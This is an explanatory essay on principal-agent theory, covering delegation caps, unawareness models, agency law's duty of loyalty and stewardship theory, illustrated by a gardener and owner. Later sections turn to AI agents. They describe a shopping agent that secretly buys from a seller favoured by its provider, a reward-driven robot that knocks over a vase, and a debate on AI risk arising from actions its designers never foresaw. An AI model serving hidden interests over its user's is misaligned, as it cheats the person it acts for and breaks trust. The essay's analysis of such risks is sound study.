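The cap beats keeping control, even though control would let the owner refuse to pay for the gardener's tastes. Alonso and Matouschek describe a trade-off between the loss from biased decisions and the benefit of better information. If the owner lets the gardener have his extra 0.1, he has no reason to exaggerate, so her decisions reflect what he knows. Giving way to him in low states also helps keep him honest in higher ones. At the top of the scale there are no higher states, so she can stop giving way there and lose very little information.

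| Bias *b* | Most messages possible | Loss with advice | Loss with full freedom | Loss with a cap at 1 − *b* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.016 | 0.0025 | 0.0023 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.031 | 0.010 | 0.0087 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.061 | 0.040 | 0.029 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.054 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.083 | 0.25 | 0.083 |

The cap matters most when the bias is moderately large. At a bias of 0.3, the expert's advice is worthless and giving him full freedom is worse than ignoring him, but a cap at 0.7 removes about a third of the loss the principal would face deciding alone. At a bias of 0.5, the cap leaves him no real choice, so the principal does no better than she would alone.

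### Keeping the promise

A cap works only if the owner keeps her word. When the gardener sets a budget of 6,000, she can infer that the garden needs 5,000, and she will be tempted to cut the extra 1,000. If he expects her to, he will adjust his choice to offset the cut, and the arrangement becomes cheap talk again. Anesi and Seidmann (2009), in *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States*, describe delegation as cheap talk in which the principal first commits to a response to every possible message.

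Alonso and Matouschek study a principal who cannot sign such a commitment but deals with a long series of agents, who will stop trusting her if she breaks her word once. If she cares enough about the future, she can sustain the ideal cap. Otherwise she can offer only a short menu of decisions. For example, a dean might let a department hire two junior professors or one senior one, but not three juniors, even in a year with excellent junior candidates. Dessein found that keeping a veto usually makes the principal worse off, unless the conflict of interest is extreme.

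The best limit also depends on which states are likely. Alonso and Matouschek find that the principal should ignore the agent altogether if small budgets are much more common than large ones and the bias is large enough. Their later paper, *Optimal delegation* (2008), shows that when the two parties' preferences are sufficiently aligned, the principal does best to let the agent choose anything within an interval.

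When there are only a few possible states, the principal may also need to forbid a middle option. Anesi and Seidmann's example is a judge instructing a jury. Many people believe that juries are too keen to reach some verdict, and may settle on a lesser charge when the evidence for murder is unclear. The judge therefore tells them to convict on a charge only if they agree that the defendant committed that particular offence. This rules out the compromise while still allowing a murder conviction or an acquittal.

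### How people behave in the laboratory

Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof (2026), in *Leveraging private information when interests diverge*, tested these choices in an experiment with three projects and four possible states. Only the worker could observe the state. In three states the manager and the worker preferred the same project. In the fourth, the manager's favourite project paid her 120 and him 10, the worker's favourite paid her 10 and him 120, and a compromise paid them 80 each. In theory, a manager who delegates should give the worker full freedom if the chance of conflict is below 30%, ban his favourite project if it is between 30% and about 48%, and leave him only one project if it is higher.

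Managers tightened the limits as conflict became more likely. However, their choice between delegating and asking for advice had no clear relationship to how well interests were aligned, and many kept control. Keeping control did less harm than it might seem to, because the workers almost always told the truth when interests agreed and distorted it mainly when interests conflicted. Their advice was more informative than the simplest version of the theory predicts.

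Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof suggest that a modest share of managers who take messages at face value may be enough to keep informative communication worthwhile. This explanation is tentative because their measure of a manager's credulity did not strongly predict the manager's behavior. The experiment also does not directly test Dessein's result, which assumes that the principal knows the expert's bias, because the managers did not know whether their interests conflicted with the expert's at all.

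### Announcing which proposals are acceptable

The expert in these models already knows the state, but an agent often has to search. Kleinberg and Kleinberg consider an agent who examines *n* candidates and proposes one of them. The principal sees only the proposal, and can either accept it or reject it and get nothing. They compare her result with what she could expect if she examined the same *n* candidates and chose one herself.

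She can guarantee herself at least half of that by announcing a minimum value, measured by her own preferences, and rejecting any proposal below it. One way is to set the minimum so that there is an even chance that at least one candidate reaches it. She then gets at least the minimum half of the time. For any particular candidate, there is also at least an even chance that none of the others reaches the minimum. In that case, if the candidate itself reaches the minimum, the agent has to propose it, however little he likes it. She therefore expects at least half of the minimum plus half of the total amount by which the candidates can be expected to exceed it. This sum is at least half of what the best candidate is worth to her on average.

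Suppose the owner sends her gardener to look at ten trees and choose one. The trees' values to her are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and his taste is the exact opposite of hers. If she chose for herself, she could expect a tree worth 0.91. If she accepts whatever he chooses, she can expect 0.09. If she rejects everything below 0.93, she can expect about 0.48, although half the time she gets no tree. A minimum of 0.7 would be better in this case, bringing her about 0.76, but the 0.93 minimum comes with a guarantee that holds whatever his preferences are.

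The principal needs to know how many candidates the agent examines and how likely each value is, but she doesn't need to know his preferences. The values must not be negative, she must be able to recognise the value of a proposal, and he must be unable to propose something he hasn't found. The guarantee rises from one half to about 63% if the candidates' values to the two parties are independent and vary continuously. If she can also see what each proposal is worth to him, and sets a higher bar for those he would particularly enjoy, it rises to about 74.5% when there are many candidates.

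### When the bias disappears

As the expert's bias gets smaller, more intervals fit on the scale and his advice becomes more precise. When *b* reaches zero in this model, he wants what the principal wants, so he can report the state exactly and she can act on his report without any loss. Delegation then works equally well, and the cap rises to 1 and no longer restricts him.

This works because the model extends the shared-model assumption to language, so the principal also knows what the expert's messages mean. In *Noisy talk*, Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007) explain that messages in such models get their meaning only from the sender's equilibrium strategy. A gardener who said "low" whenever the garden needed a lot of money would be just as useful if the owner knew he talked this way. The theory doesn't explain how she would come to know it. Even with no bias, there is another equilibrium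 in which she ignores him and he talks at random. Theorists usually assume that the parties settle on the most informative equilibrium instead.

Blume and colleagues mention that a listener may misunderstand a word, but they model this as noise, in which a random message replaces the expert's with a fixed probability. They find that, for almost every level of bias, a little noise can improve advice. In their model, both parties know how often the noise occurs, and it doesn't depend on what the expert was trying to say. The mistake about the foxgloves was different, because the gardener would have made it every time and neither party knew it was possible.

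Anesi and Seidmann come closer to a difference in frames by comparing an expert with an amateur who cannot tell certain states apart. They find that for intermediate levels of bias, some amateur serves the principal better than the expert. But the principal knows exactly which states the amateur confuses, so her model still covers everything he can perceive. Theories of contracts under limited awareness drop this assumption. Theories of codes between people who share a goal keep it but limit the number of words they can use.

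Suppose, finally, that the gardener has no bias but counts the garden wall, which costs 1,000 pounds a year to maintain, as part of the garden. The owner pays for the wall out of the household budget, so to her his figures are always 1,000 too high, as if he had a bias of 0.1. If she treats this as a conflict of interest and caps his spending at 9,000, her expected squared error is still about 0.0087. Asking him what his figures include would reduce it to zero. She could also subtract 1,000 from his next figure without telling him why. The sincere gardener would have no reason to change his estimate, but a biased one who expected the deduction would add another 1,000.

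## When the parties do not share one model of the situation

The owner who caps her gardener's spending because his figures include the wall could clear up the matter with one question, but she might not think to ask it. The shared-model assumption rules out such oversights. Some economic theorists have studied frame gaps by dropping parts of the assumption and working out what the parties would then do.

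Much of this work concerns unawareness, which is different from uncertainty. Suppose the lawn has turned yellow. An owner who is uncertain whether the cause is drought or fungus can give each a probability and ask the gardener which it is. If she has never heard of lawn grubs, she gives them no probability, not even zero, and she cannot ask about them. The standard economic model of knowledge cannot represent this kind of ignorance, because it assumes that everyone knows the full list of states and lacks only information about which one is true. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini reached this conclusion in a 1998 paper, *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness*.

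### Whether to mention effort

*Incentives for Unaware Agents* (von Thadden and Zhao, 2012) presents a standard hidden-action model, except that the agent may not realise that he can choose how hard he works. An unaware agent works at a level set by habit or upbringing, like an employee who keeps her tools in good condition because she learned to as a child. A bonus has no effect on him because he does not see how his effort affects the result.

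The principal knows this habitual level. She can offer a flat wage and say nothing about effort, or she can spell out the effort she wants, which makes the agent aware that he has a choice. He will then make that effort only if the contract makes it worth his while, which exposes him to risk.

With the numbers used earlier for the gardener's contract (*c* = 1, *r* = 2, *s* = 0.5), the best contract with an aware gardener produces a surplus of 0.25. An unaware gardener with habitual effort *τ* needs a flat wage that covers his cost, *τ*²/2, so the surplus is *τ* − *τ*²/2, which is more than 0.25 when *τ* is between about 0.29 and 1.71. The owner therefore says nothing to a gardener whose habitual effort is 0.5, since the surplus is then 0.375. If it is 0.2, the surplus is only 0.18, so she does better to explain.

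She also explains the situation to him if his habitual effort is 1.8. That effort again gives a surplus of 0.18, because he is overworking and his wage has to compensate him for it. Von Thadden and Zhao mention managers with an engineering background who make products more sophisticated than the market wants.

The owner's problem is harder if some gardeners know that they have a choice and she can't tell which ones. If habitual effort is 1, an unaware gardener on a flat wage of 0.5 leaves her with 0.5. An aware gardener takes the same wage and does nothing, so the owner loses 0.5. When a share *λ* of gardeners are aware, she can expect 0.5 − *λ* from each, which is more than 0.25 only while *λ* is below a quarter. Offering a choice of two contracts can raise this limit, but von Thadden and Zhao prove, under fairly general conditions, that the principal does best to tell everybody once enough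 agents are aware. Unawareness therefore tends to persist only where it is common.

When the principal chooses silence in this model, she earns more, the aware agents get more than they would under incentive pay, and the unaware agents do as well as they would otherwise. Von Thadden and Zhao conclude that a government would have no reason to inform the workers if the principal knows all of the agent's options. They also assume that an agent who learns about his own effort cannot use this knowledge to get a better job elsewhere, though in practice the chance of a better job might be one of the best reasons to tell him.

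If the contracts on offer make no sense to a suspicious agent, he may wonder what he is missing and find out. The principal then gains less from keeping quiet, so she is more likely to tell everyone.

Agents can overlook events as well as actions. In *Asymmetric Awareness and Moral Hazard*, Auster (2013) studies a principal who knows of contingencies that the agent has never considered. A gardener who has never thought of the pond pump burning out will accept a contract under which he pays for it, so the owner may gain by not mentioning the risk. But if she leaves it out of the contract, she cannot use a burnt-out pump as evidence that he never cleaned the filter. Auster finds that the best contract reveals contingencies that are improbable but highly informative about the agent's effort, because the principal gains little by staying silent about a rare event.

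### Hiding the middle options

*Optimal Delegation and Information Transmission under Limited Awareness* (Auster and Pavoni, 2021) starts from Holmström's delegation model and considers a principal who knows of fewer options than the agent. It assumes that she can permit only options she can name, even if she suspects that there are others.

Suppose the garden owner now has to choose among planting schemes with different prices. As before, the garden needs between 0 and 10,000 pounds' worth of work, only the gardener will learn how much, and he would always like to spend 1,000 pounds more than it needs. If she knew every scheme, she would permit all those costing up to 9,000 pounds. If she knows none at first, but he can describe schemes to her before he learns what this year requires, his best plan is to describe all except those costing between about 8,170 and 9,830 pounds.

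His reasoning goes as follows, on the scale where 1 stands for 10,000 pounds.

1. The owner will permit a scheme above 0.9 only if it is at least as close to 0.9 as the closest one she knows below it. He therefore hides everything between 0.9 − *d* and 0.9 + *d*.
2. A larger *d* lets him spend more in years of great need. In more moderate years, it costs him schemes he would have liked to use.
3. The two effects balance when *d*²/2 = 0.02 − 0.2*d*, which gives *d* ≈ 0.083.

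The owner is then barely willing to permit the scheme at 9,830 pounds. Without it, the gardener would spend 8,170 in every year of great need, and she would not benefit from what he knows about those years. Her expected squared error rises from 0.0087 to 0.0095, while his loss falls from 0.0027 to 0.0009.

If she does not know the scheme at the cap, he always benefits from hiding at least a few schemes. With all the schemes up to 9,000 pounds available, he gets exactly what he wants in moderate years, so he loses almost nothing if the outcome is slightly different, while the higher limit helps him in every year when 9,000 pounds is too little. If she already knows the scheme at 9,000 pounds, he gains nothing by hiding the others, so he describes them all.

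The way she writes the contract matters too. If she listed the schemes he may *not* use, he would not tell her about any, because any scheme she had not heard of would be allowed.

The gardener may get another chance to speak once he knows what the garden needs. If he then proposes the hidden scheme at 9,000 pounds, the owner can infer that he prefers it to those at 8,170 and 9,830, so the garden must need roughly between 7,590 and 8,410. She is therefore glad to accept. An owner who knew all the schemes would realise that he had chosen the one exactly 1,000 pounds above the need, and would want to cut the extra. The unaware owner can't work this out because she doesn't know that he would have proposed a slightly different scheme in a year when the garden needed slightly more or less.

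Less awareness can improve communication. In the published version of their paper, Auster and Pavoni (2024) show that the principal can use renegotiation to reach options she could not describe when she wrote the contract, which ultimately benefits both sides. But the agent has more reason to withhold information at first if he expects to renegotiate.

Some evidence comes from Italian retail investors. In household surveys from the 1990s, only half of the potential investors had heard of mutual funds. In a companion paper, Auster and Pavoni use customers' own reports to show that less knowledgeable investors get menus with fewer products, which they perceive as more extreme. This fits the model, although an adviser might also shorten the menu for customers who find a long one confusing.

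### An expert who is less sure

People who consider the same possibilities may still disagree about how likely they are. Ross's early model ruled out such disagreement, but Ilinov, Matveenko and colleagues (2022) show in *Optimally Biased Expertise* that it can help a principal who delegates. In their model, the expert would choose the same action as the principal if both knew the state, but he starts with no private information and must use his own resources to investigate.

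In a simple version, a president appoints a minister to choose between two policies. The right policy is worth 1 to both of them and the wrong one 0. The minister can find out which is right, but investigating lowers his own payoff by, say, 0.3. The president is 80% sure that the first policy is right. A minister who agrees with her expects 0.8 if he picks that policy without investigating and 0.7 if he investigates, so he doesn't investigate. A minister who thinks the two policies are equally likely to be right expects 0.5 without investigating and 0.7 with it, so he investigates and always chooses correctly. Given her own beliefs, the president therefore expects a payoff of 1 from appointing the second minister and 0.8 from appointing the one who agrees with her.

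In the full model, the expert can also choose what to investigate and how thoroughly, with effort proportional to the uncertainty he expects to remove. He learns relatively more about the state he already thinks likely, so an expert whose expectations differ from the principal's makes decisions that look biased to her. She does best with an expert who leans the same way she does, but less strongly. With two states and two policies, the best expert's odds are the square root of hers, as long as learning takes little enough effort that he still investigates. For example, a president who is 80% sure of one state (odds of 4 to 1) should appoint a minister who is about 67% sure of it (2 to 1).

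The result holds only if the principal does not have to pay for the investigation and knows the expert's opinion before she appoints him, perhaps from his public record. Although the two disagree, there is no frame gap between them, since both know the same two policies and agree on what would make each one right.

### Delegating every decision or only some

*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) examines how much a principal and an agent can differ before the principal should stop delegating. It was written with AI systems in mind, but its mathematics applies to any agent. It covers three kinds of difference: how good the agent's beliefs are (accuracy), how closely his aims match the principal's (value alignment), and which options and decision problems are open to him (reach).

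Suppose the two share the same values, and the owner is thinking of letting the gardener make every decision that could ever come up. Theorem 3.2, which Herrmann and colleagues take from earlier work by Dorst and colleagues, states that this is right for her if and only if she totally trusts his beliefs. Total trust means that for every quantity *X* and every threshold *t*,

E[*X* | the agent expects *X* to be at least *t*] ≥ *t*,

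where E is the principal's own expectation. In other words, if she learned that he expects at least *t*, she would expect at least *t* too.

An example shows why she needs so much trust. Suppose she would expect only 40 apples from a tree after learning that the gardener expected at least 50. The choice is between the tree's crop and a guaranteed 50 apples. The gardener would take the crop whenever he expected at least 50, which by her estimate would lose ten apples each time. She would rather make this decision herself and take the guaranteed apples.

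Theorem 3.4 allows the agent's values to differ as well. It assumes that the agent knows his own beliefs and values, that the parties can combine acts freely, and some more technical conditions. The principal should then hand over every decision if and only if, for any two acts *A* and *B*, the agent strictly prefers *A* to *B* whenever she would after learning his beliefs and values. Herrmann and colleagues speak of near-perfect alignment because this must hold for every pair of acts. In the proof, they take a pair of acts on which the principal and agent disagree and construct a decision whose options differ only in the circumstances where the two disagree. The agent chooses the option that she likes less, and she gains nothing in other circumstances to make up for it.

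The gardener who always wants to spend 1,000 pounds too much fails this test. The owner still benefits from letting him set the budget, because his knowledge of the garden outweighs his extravagance. But suppose the choice is between spending exactly what the garden needs and spending 1,000 pounds more. Choosing correctly requires no knowledge of the garden, and he would get it wrong every time. The owner gives him this choice if she delegates all decisions, but she can keep it if she delegates only the budget.

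Differences in belief can also be harmless within a narrow range of decisions. Herrmann and colleagues describe a principal who gives rain a 50% chance and is about to be offered a bet that pays 1 − *x* if it rains and costs her *x* if it doesn't. The agent will put the chance of rain at either 60% or 40%. She thinks his estimates are far too timid, and that it will certainly rain if he puts the chance at 60% and certainly stay dry if he puts it at 40%. At *x* = 0.55, she would turn down the bet, but she expects him to accept it exactly when it is going to rain, for an average gain of 0.225. At *x* = 0.9, both would turn it down. By her own beliefs, he never does worse than she would at any *x*, so she should let him decide.

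But she would not let him decide on a bet at 0.9 that counts only if his estimate is 60%, because she would want to take it and he would refuse. The two parties in this example have the same values and differ only in their beliefs, as the conference version (2026) makes clear.

Delegation can be worthwhile if the agent can reach more options than the principal, even if the agent is no better at deciding. In another example, Alice faces three boxes with expected payoffs of 2, 0 and −1.67. She leaves the last one closed, so she averages 0.67 per box. Bob decides exactly as she does but can also reach boxes worth 2.5 and 5, so he averages 1.90. Alice would gain from delegating to him even if he kept 1 per box for himself. Greater reach can also do harm if it exposes the agent to worse problems.

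One of Herrmann and colleagues' numerical examples overstates what Alice should pay Bob to decide for her whether to open a box. The box contains −400, 25, 100 or 225 dollars with equal probability, and Alice would not open it on her own. Bob is more cautious than she is, but he can rule out one of the amounts before he decides. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that she should pay him 50 dollars, but averaging her payoffs over their twelve cases shows that his decisions are worth only about 23 dollars to her. The theorems do not depend on this example.

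Their theory keeps a weaker form of the shared-model assumption. The parties may differ in beliefs, values and reach, but they describe acts and consequences in the same way. The principal also needs a probability for every kind of problem the agent might meet, including those that only the agent can reach. An owner who has never heard of lawn grubs, for example, cannot assign a probability to a grub problem.

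### The dispute over models of unawareness

In a debate about AI risk, the economist Robin Hanson disagreed with Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson about whether models of unawareness can teach us much. Hanson argued that a scenario in which people lose out as AI systems become more capable implied enormous agency rents, meaning gains to the agent beyond what the principal would need to give him to do the job. In his view, anyone who thinks that AI is radically different from the cases in the large economic literature on agency has to argue for that.

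Carlier and Davidson replied that this literature is not evidence against accidents in which an AI system does something its designers never thought of. In nearly all the models, the principal knows every action the agent could take, which rules out such accidents by assumption. They also doubted that modelling a principal who is unaware of some actions would help. In one model they cite, an employer does not know that an employee can improve his short-term results in ways that harm the firm's future. Predictably, the employee gains and the employer loses. They argued that the real uncertainty is whether a principal will overlook a catastrophic action, and the modeller settles that by assumption. Any list of what a superintelligent system might do would also be highly speculative.

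Hanson answered that ordinary agency relationships are full of unawareness, so economists would have had strong reason to add it to their models if models without it had failed to explain a large part of real agency problems. He did not mind that the conclusions follow quickly from the assumptions, because the same is true of supply and demand, which is still a useful model. Carlier and Davidson accepted that their scenario involves unawareness on a very different scale from ordinary human cases, and that this counts against the scenario to some extent. But they thought unawareness on that scale was a fairly natural consequence of a sudden and massive gap in intelligence.

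Some results of the models described above are hard to guess, which supports Hanson on one point. For example, it isn't obvious that an agent would hide moderate options and reveal extreme ones, or that an employer would have to inform a worker who is too diligent. The theory also isn't limited to naive employees, since *Moral Hazard With Unawareness* (Zhao, 2008) lets either party be the unaware one.

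Carlier and Davidson are right, however, that a principal cannot use any of these models to find out whether she has overlooked something, because the modeller decides what is on each party's list before the analysis begins. An owner who studied the model of the planting schemes would learn that her gardener has a reason to hide some schemes, but not which schemes those are or whether any exist.

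### Closing a gap and living with one

In some of these models, one party removes the difference in understanding by telling the other what is missing. In others, the parties only adapt to the difference or profit from it.

| Work | What differs | Who closes the gap, and when | What happens otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Von Thadden and Zhao | The agent does not know that he can choose his effort. | The principal, if his habits are far from ideal or enough other agents already know | She saves the cost of incentive pay. |
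| Auster | The agent overlooks some events. | The principal, for rare events that reveal a lot about effort | She exploits his incomplete picture. |
| Auster and Pavoni | The principal has not considered some options. | The agent, except for options near the cap she would choose | He gets a higher limit. |
| Ilinov and colleagues | The parties disagree about probabilities. | Nobody | The principal benefits from an expert who investigates more. |
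| Herrmann and colleagues | Beliefs, values and reach differ. | Nobody | The principal accepts the differences where delegation still pays. |

Only the first three works concern what a party is able to consider. In each, the better informed party could tell the other what they are missing in a sentence or two, but stays silent because of a conflict of interest. In the planting schemes example, the gardener hides a range about 1.7 times his bias, so the range shrinks to zero as his interests approach the owner's. Likewise, if an unaware gardener shared the owner's aims, the owner could tell him everything about effort, because she would not need to pay him extra to make that effort.

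These models therefore suggest that a gap in understanding between people who want the same thing will last only until they talk, provided that one of them knows what the other is missing and the other understands the explanation at once. Von Thadden and Zhao acknowledge that some agents may be so set in their ways that no explanation changes what they do. The gardener who pulled up the foxgloves would have understood an explanation. He would also gladly have told the owner what he was about to remove, but it didn't occur to him that she might want to know.

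## Human agents who are expected to be loyal

The gardener who exaggerates his budget and the one who hides planting schemes both have their own agendas, but it isn't clear how many real agents do. American lawyers, by contrast, presume that someone who agrees to act for another person owes that person loyalty, whether or not the contract mentions it. Some management theorists go further and argue that many managers would serve their principals faithfully without any legal duty.

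### The duty of loyalty

The usual reference on American agency law is the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a summary of judge-made law that courts often follow but are not bound by. It defines agency more narrowly than economists do, because both parties must agree that the agent will act on the principal's behalf and under her control. A gardener who orders roses on the owner's account is her agent in this sense, but two companies that propose a merger to a regulator are not the regulator's agents.

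Under section 8.01 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an agent has a fiduciary duty "to act loyally for the principal's benefit" in everything connected with the relationship. Later sections forbid the agent to take a benefit from a third party for acting on the principal's behalf, to compete with the principal, or to use the principal's property or confidential information for the agent's own purposes. The principal can consent to any of these, but only if the agent acts in good faith and discloses every material fact that the agent knows or should know, except facts the principal already knows or doesn't want to know.

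In an example from *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025), a principal sends an agent to buy 100 widgets for $10,000, and he finds them for $9,000. He could bill her for the full amount and keep the difference. In the theory of hidden action, she would expect him to do so and design the contract with this in mind. Under the duty of loyalty, however, the $1,000 already belongs to her. An agent must also pass on what he learns while doing the work, so the gardener who kept quiet about the mid-priced planting schemes would probably be in breach.

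The law requires agents to be loyal but doesn't assume that they are loyal by nature. Desai and Riedl (2026) point out in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* that a disloyal agent can lose pay he has already earned and face punitive damages and, in some cases, criminal penalties. These sanctions would be unnecessary if agents never had agendas of their own. Because loyalty is a legal duty, a principal is entitled to expect it and doesn't have to foresee every way the agent might enrich himself.

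### One urgent document

A loyal agent still has to work out what the principal wants. Section 2.02 addresses this by defining actual authority, the power to act for the principal that she has really given him. It covers whatever she told him to do or implied, and any steps necessary or incidental to achieving her objectives, "as the agent reasonably understands the principal's manifestations and objectives" when he decides how to act. A manifestation is anything the principal says or does that conveys her wishes. Open Casebook introduces the rule with the example of someone who asks a mechanic to repair the brakes. She does not need to authorise him to turn a half-inch socket counterclockwise, but the request would hardly cover opening a laboratory to develop new braking technology.

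Desai and Riedl consider a harder case. At three in the afternoon, a man hands his assistant a document that has to reach an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning. He says it is urgent and picks up the phone before she can ask anything. She can send it overnight by FedEx for $150, UPS for $100 or the US Postal Service for $75, and she chooses FedEx.

1. His instruction set a destination and a deadline but did not mention a carrier or a price, so she had to fill in both.
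2. The question is whether she believed that he would agree to her choice, and whether a reasonable person with the same knowledge could have believed it.
3. He had stressed the urgency, given no limit on cost, and FedEx is a common way to send such things. Desai and Riedl conclude that she probably had the authority.
4. If she paid out of her own pocket, he therefore has to reimburse her.

If he had set a limit of $100, she would have exceeded her authority by spending $150, and in Riedl and Desai's view might have to pay the extra $50 herself.

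The law treats interpretation and loyalty separately, as small changes to the story show. Suppose she charters a small plane for $4,000 because she is terrified of letting her employer down. She is entirely loyal, but she has no authority, because no reasonable assistant would have understood him to want that. If she instead sends the document by FedEx because the manager of the local branch gives her a gift for every parcel, the choice of carrier may still be reasonable, but she has breached her duty of loyalty by taking the gift. And if she knows that her employer refuses to pay FedEx prices, she cannot rely on the fact that a stranger might have thought the choice reasonable, because she did not believe it herself.

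Under the same rule, a gardener in his first week who hears "clear the weeds" and pulls up everything that nobody planted, including the foxgloves, may well have acted reasonably. His case is weaker if he has worked there for years and has seen the owner leave the foxgloves standing each summer. A professional's case would be weaker still, because the law expects agents with special skills to use them, and he ought to recognise a plant that many people grow on purpose.

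In effect, the rule settles a frame gap according to whose understanding was unusual. If the agent understood the words as a reasonable person in his position would, the principal bears the loss. Otherwise, the agent may have to pay. This gives the principal a reason to be clear and the agent a reason to ask when in doubt. The rule is less useful when neither has any doubt, as with the foxgloves, because it then only determines who pays for them.

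A principal can authorise something she never thought about. The American Law Institute's *11th Circuit Court of Appeals Cites Restatement 3rd of Agency* (2018) reports on a dispute over roof shingles whose packaging carried contract terms. The homeowners had hired roofers, who ordered the shingles, opened the packages and installed them. The court held that the terms bound the homeowners. Opening the packages was part of the job they had given the roofers, though few people who hire a roofer think of him as someone who agrees to contracts for them.

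### What fills the gaps in a contract

The man with the urgent document could in principle have written instructions for every carrier, price and weather forecast. Economists call a contract incomplete if it leaves some situations uncovered. Practically every contract is incomplete, because writing everything down takes too long, the parties cannot foresee everything, and they cannot prove to a court some things that both of them can see.

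Benthall and Shekman (2023), in *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence*, describe two justifications for fiduciary duties. The first is that the principal is vulnerable. A patient entrusts her body to a doctor and a client entrusts his money to an adviser, and neither has the expertise to check the work. The second, which they trace to the legal scholars Easterbrook and Fischel, is that the duties substitute for terms missing from the contract. A court asks what the parties would have agreed to if they had been able to negotiate everything, and holds the agent to those terms. The agent charges a little more in return for the opportunities he gives up, and the principal can hire him without first writing an impossibly long contract.

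Courts have gradually turned these broad duties into specific ones. For example, a trustee has to follow the prudent investor rule when managing money, and many American states have brought that rule into line with modern portfolio theory. A beneficiary who has never heard of diversification is therefore entitled to a diversified portfolio. Besides correcting a conflict of interest, the rule gives her a protection she could not have written into the contract because she lacked the concept.

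Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield applied this thinking to machines in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*. A designer who rewards a robot for certain results is much like an employer writing a contract, and will leave things out for much the same reasons. Suppose a robot is rewarded for carrying boxes across a room, and one day a vase is in its path. The reward doesn't depend on the vase, so the robot knocks it over. A human worker whose contract also mentions only boxes would walk around it.

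Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield explain the difference by pointing to the community's norms and courts, which let the contract be short by filling in what it leaves out. The worker knows that people disapprove of breaking other people's property, and that an employer or a court would treat care for the vase as part of the job even though nobody wrote it down. They conclude that a machine would need some way to draw on the same norms. A better reward would help, but a designer cannot write a complete one any more than an employer can write a complete contract.

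On their argument, a principal and agent can share a model without having written down the same list of actions and outcomes, provided they belong to a community that can extend the list when something new comes up. This doesn't help where the community has no shared norm. Most people agree that vases shouldn't be broken, but whether to keep self-seeded foxgloves is a matter of taste, and asking what a reasonable person would want is little help to an owner with unusual tastes.

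### What carries over to software

Riedl and Desai compare human agents with AI agents, software that carries out tasks for a user, and find a close parallel in how the two must interpret instructions. Nobody can list every acceptable action for a program that works in the open world. Training a model to act in accordance with human values fills some of the gaps in its instructions, as implied authority does for the assistant with the document. But the model can still misread a request, as a person can. A request to buy groceries seems to include getting them at the best price, but one shopping agent spent $31.43 on a dozen eggs, including taxes and fees. After an outbreak of bird flu, it isn't clear whether a sensible shopper would pay a high price or do without the eggs.

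Loyalty is a bigger problem. In another of Riedl and Desai's examples, a user wants an item for less than $500. The agent finds it at $425 but buys it from another seller at $450, because the agent's provider has a deal with that seller. A human agent who did this would violate the duty of loyalty. The user may never notice, since the price is below her limit and she doesn't know about the lower offer. AI companies commonly train their models to be helpful, honest and harmless. Riedl and Desai argue that developers should also include loyalty to the user, and make sure sellers know whom the software is buying for.

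In this example, the provider's interests affect the agent's choices without the user's knowledge. *AI Agents' Shadow Principals* (Lee, 2025) argues that agency law has no adequate tools for hidden principals like this provider, but that lawyers should adapt it rather than give it up.

The legal sanctions do not carry over to software, which cannot consent to a relationship and, as Desai and Riedl point out, does not weigh financial or criminal liability as a person would. They therefore use agency law to specify which harms to avoid, and look for technical ways to avoid them. Many of these involve APIs, the interfaces through which programs interact. An agent can buy only what a shop's interface allows, and a developer could have the interface reject any order that does not name the buyer. Desai and Riedl conclude that developers can require software to inform its principal "with little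 room to disobey", whereas a human agent has plenty of room. This is convincing for facts that fit into a form, such as a price, but seems less certain for a language model's account of why it chose one hotel over another.

Someone is still responsible for what the software does. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable after its chatbot offered a lower fare than the airline's policy allowed. Benthall and Shekman also place the fiduciary duty on the person or company that operates the system, so its designer has to build something that lets the operator comply. They argue that the designer has to identify the system's principals and work out their best interests before he can make it loyal. A system could be perfectly loyal to a poor description of those interests, much as the willing gardener was when he neglected the soil.

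### Managers as stewards

The law expects agents to be loyal and punishes them if they are not. *Toward a Stewardship Theory of Management* (1997), by James Davis, David Schoorman and Lex Donaldson, is about agents' motives, and argues that agency theory describes some managers well and others badly. A steward, in the paper's terms, gets more satisfaction from the organisation's success than from serving himself. Even where his interests differ from the principal's, he values cooperation more than what he could gain by defecting.

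According to stewardship theory, people are more likely to be stewards if they care about achievement and personal growth, identify strongly with their organisation, and influence others through expertise and respect rather than rank. Managers are also more likely to act as stewards in firms that involve them in decisions than in firms that rely on control, so the same person could be a steward in one job and a self-interested agent in the next. A firm should give stewards more authority and freedom, because close supervision wastes their motivation.

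The principal and the manager each choose what kind of relationship to have without being sure what the other will choose. If both expect self-interest, they get an ordinary agency relationship, which limits the possible losses. If both choose stewardship, they get the best performance. When the principal trusts a self-interested manager, he exploits her and she feels betrayed. If she instead controls a manager who acts as a steward, he feels frustrated and betrayed.

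Invented numbers for the principal's gain show what is at stake for her.

| | Manager is a steward | Manager is self-interested |
|---|---|---|
| **Principal trusts him** | 10 | 2 |
| **Principal controls him** | 7 | 6 |

If the chance that he is a steward is *p*, she gets 2 + 8*p* on average by trusting him and 6 + *p* by controlling him. Trust is better only if *p* is above 4/7, or about 57%. So the theory does not imply that a principal should trust every manager, even if most managers are stewards. Her choice depends on how common stewards are and how much worse they perform under control (3 in this example).

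### What a minimum requirement does

Kosfeld and Falk (2006), in *The Hidden Costs of Control*, tried to measure this loss of performance. In their experiment, the agent started with 120 units of money and the principal with none. The agent chose how much to give up, and the principal received double that amount. Beforehand, the principal could either leave the agent free or force him to give at least a minimum, which was 5, 10 or 20 units in different groups. Agents stated what they would give in each case before learning what the principal had decided.

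A purely self-interested agent would give nothing if free to choose and exactly the minimum if the principal imposed one, so the principal should always impose a minimum. The actual averages were quite different from these predictions.

| Minimum | Self-interested agent, if controlled | Actual average, if free | Actual average, if controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 25 | 12 |
| 10 | 10 | 23 | 18 |
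| 20 | 20 | 17 | 25 |

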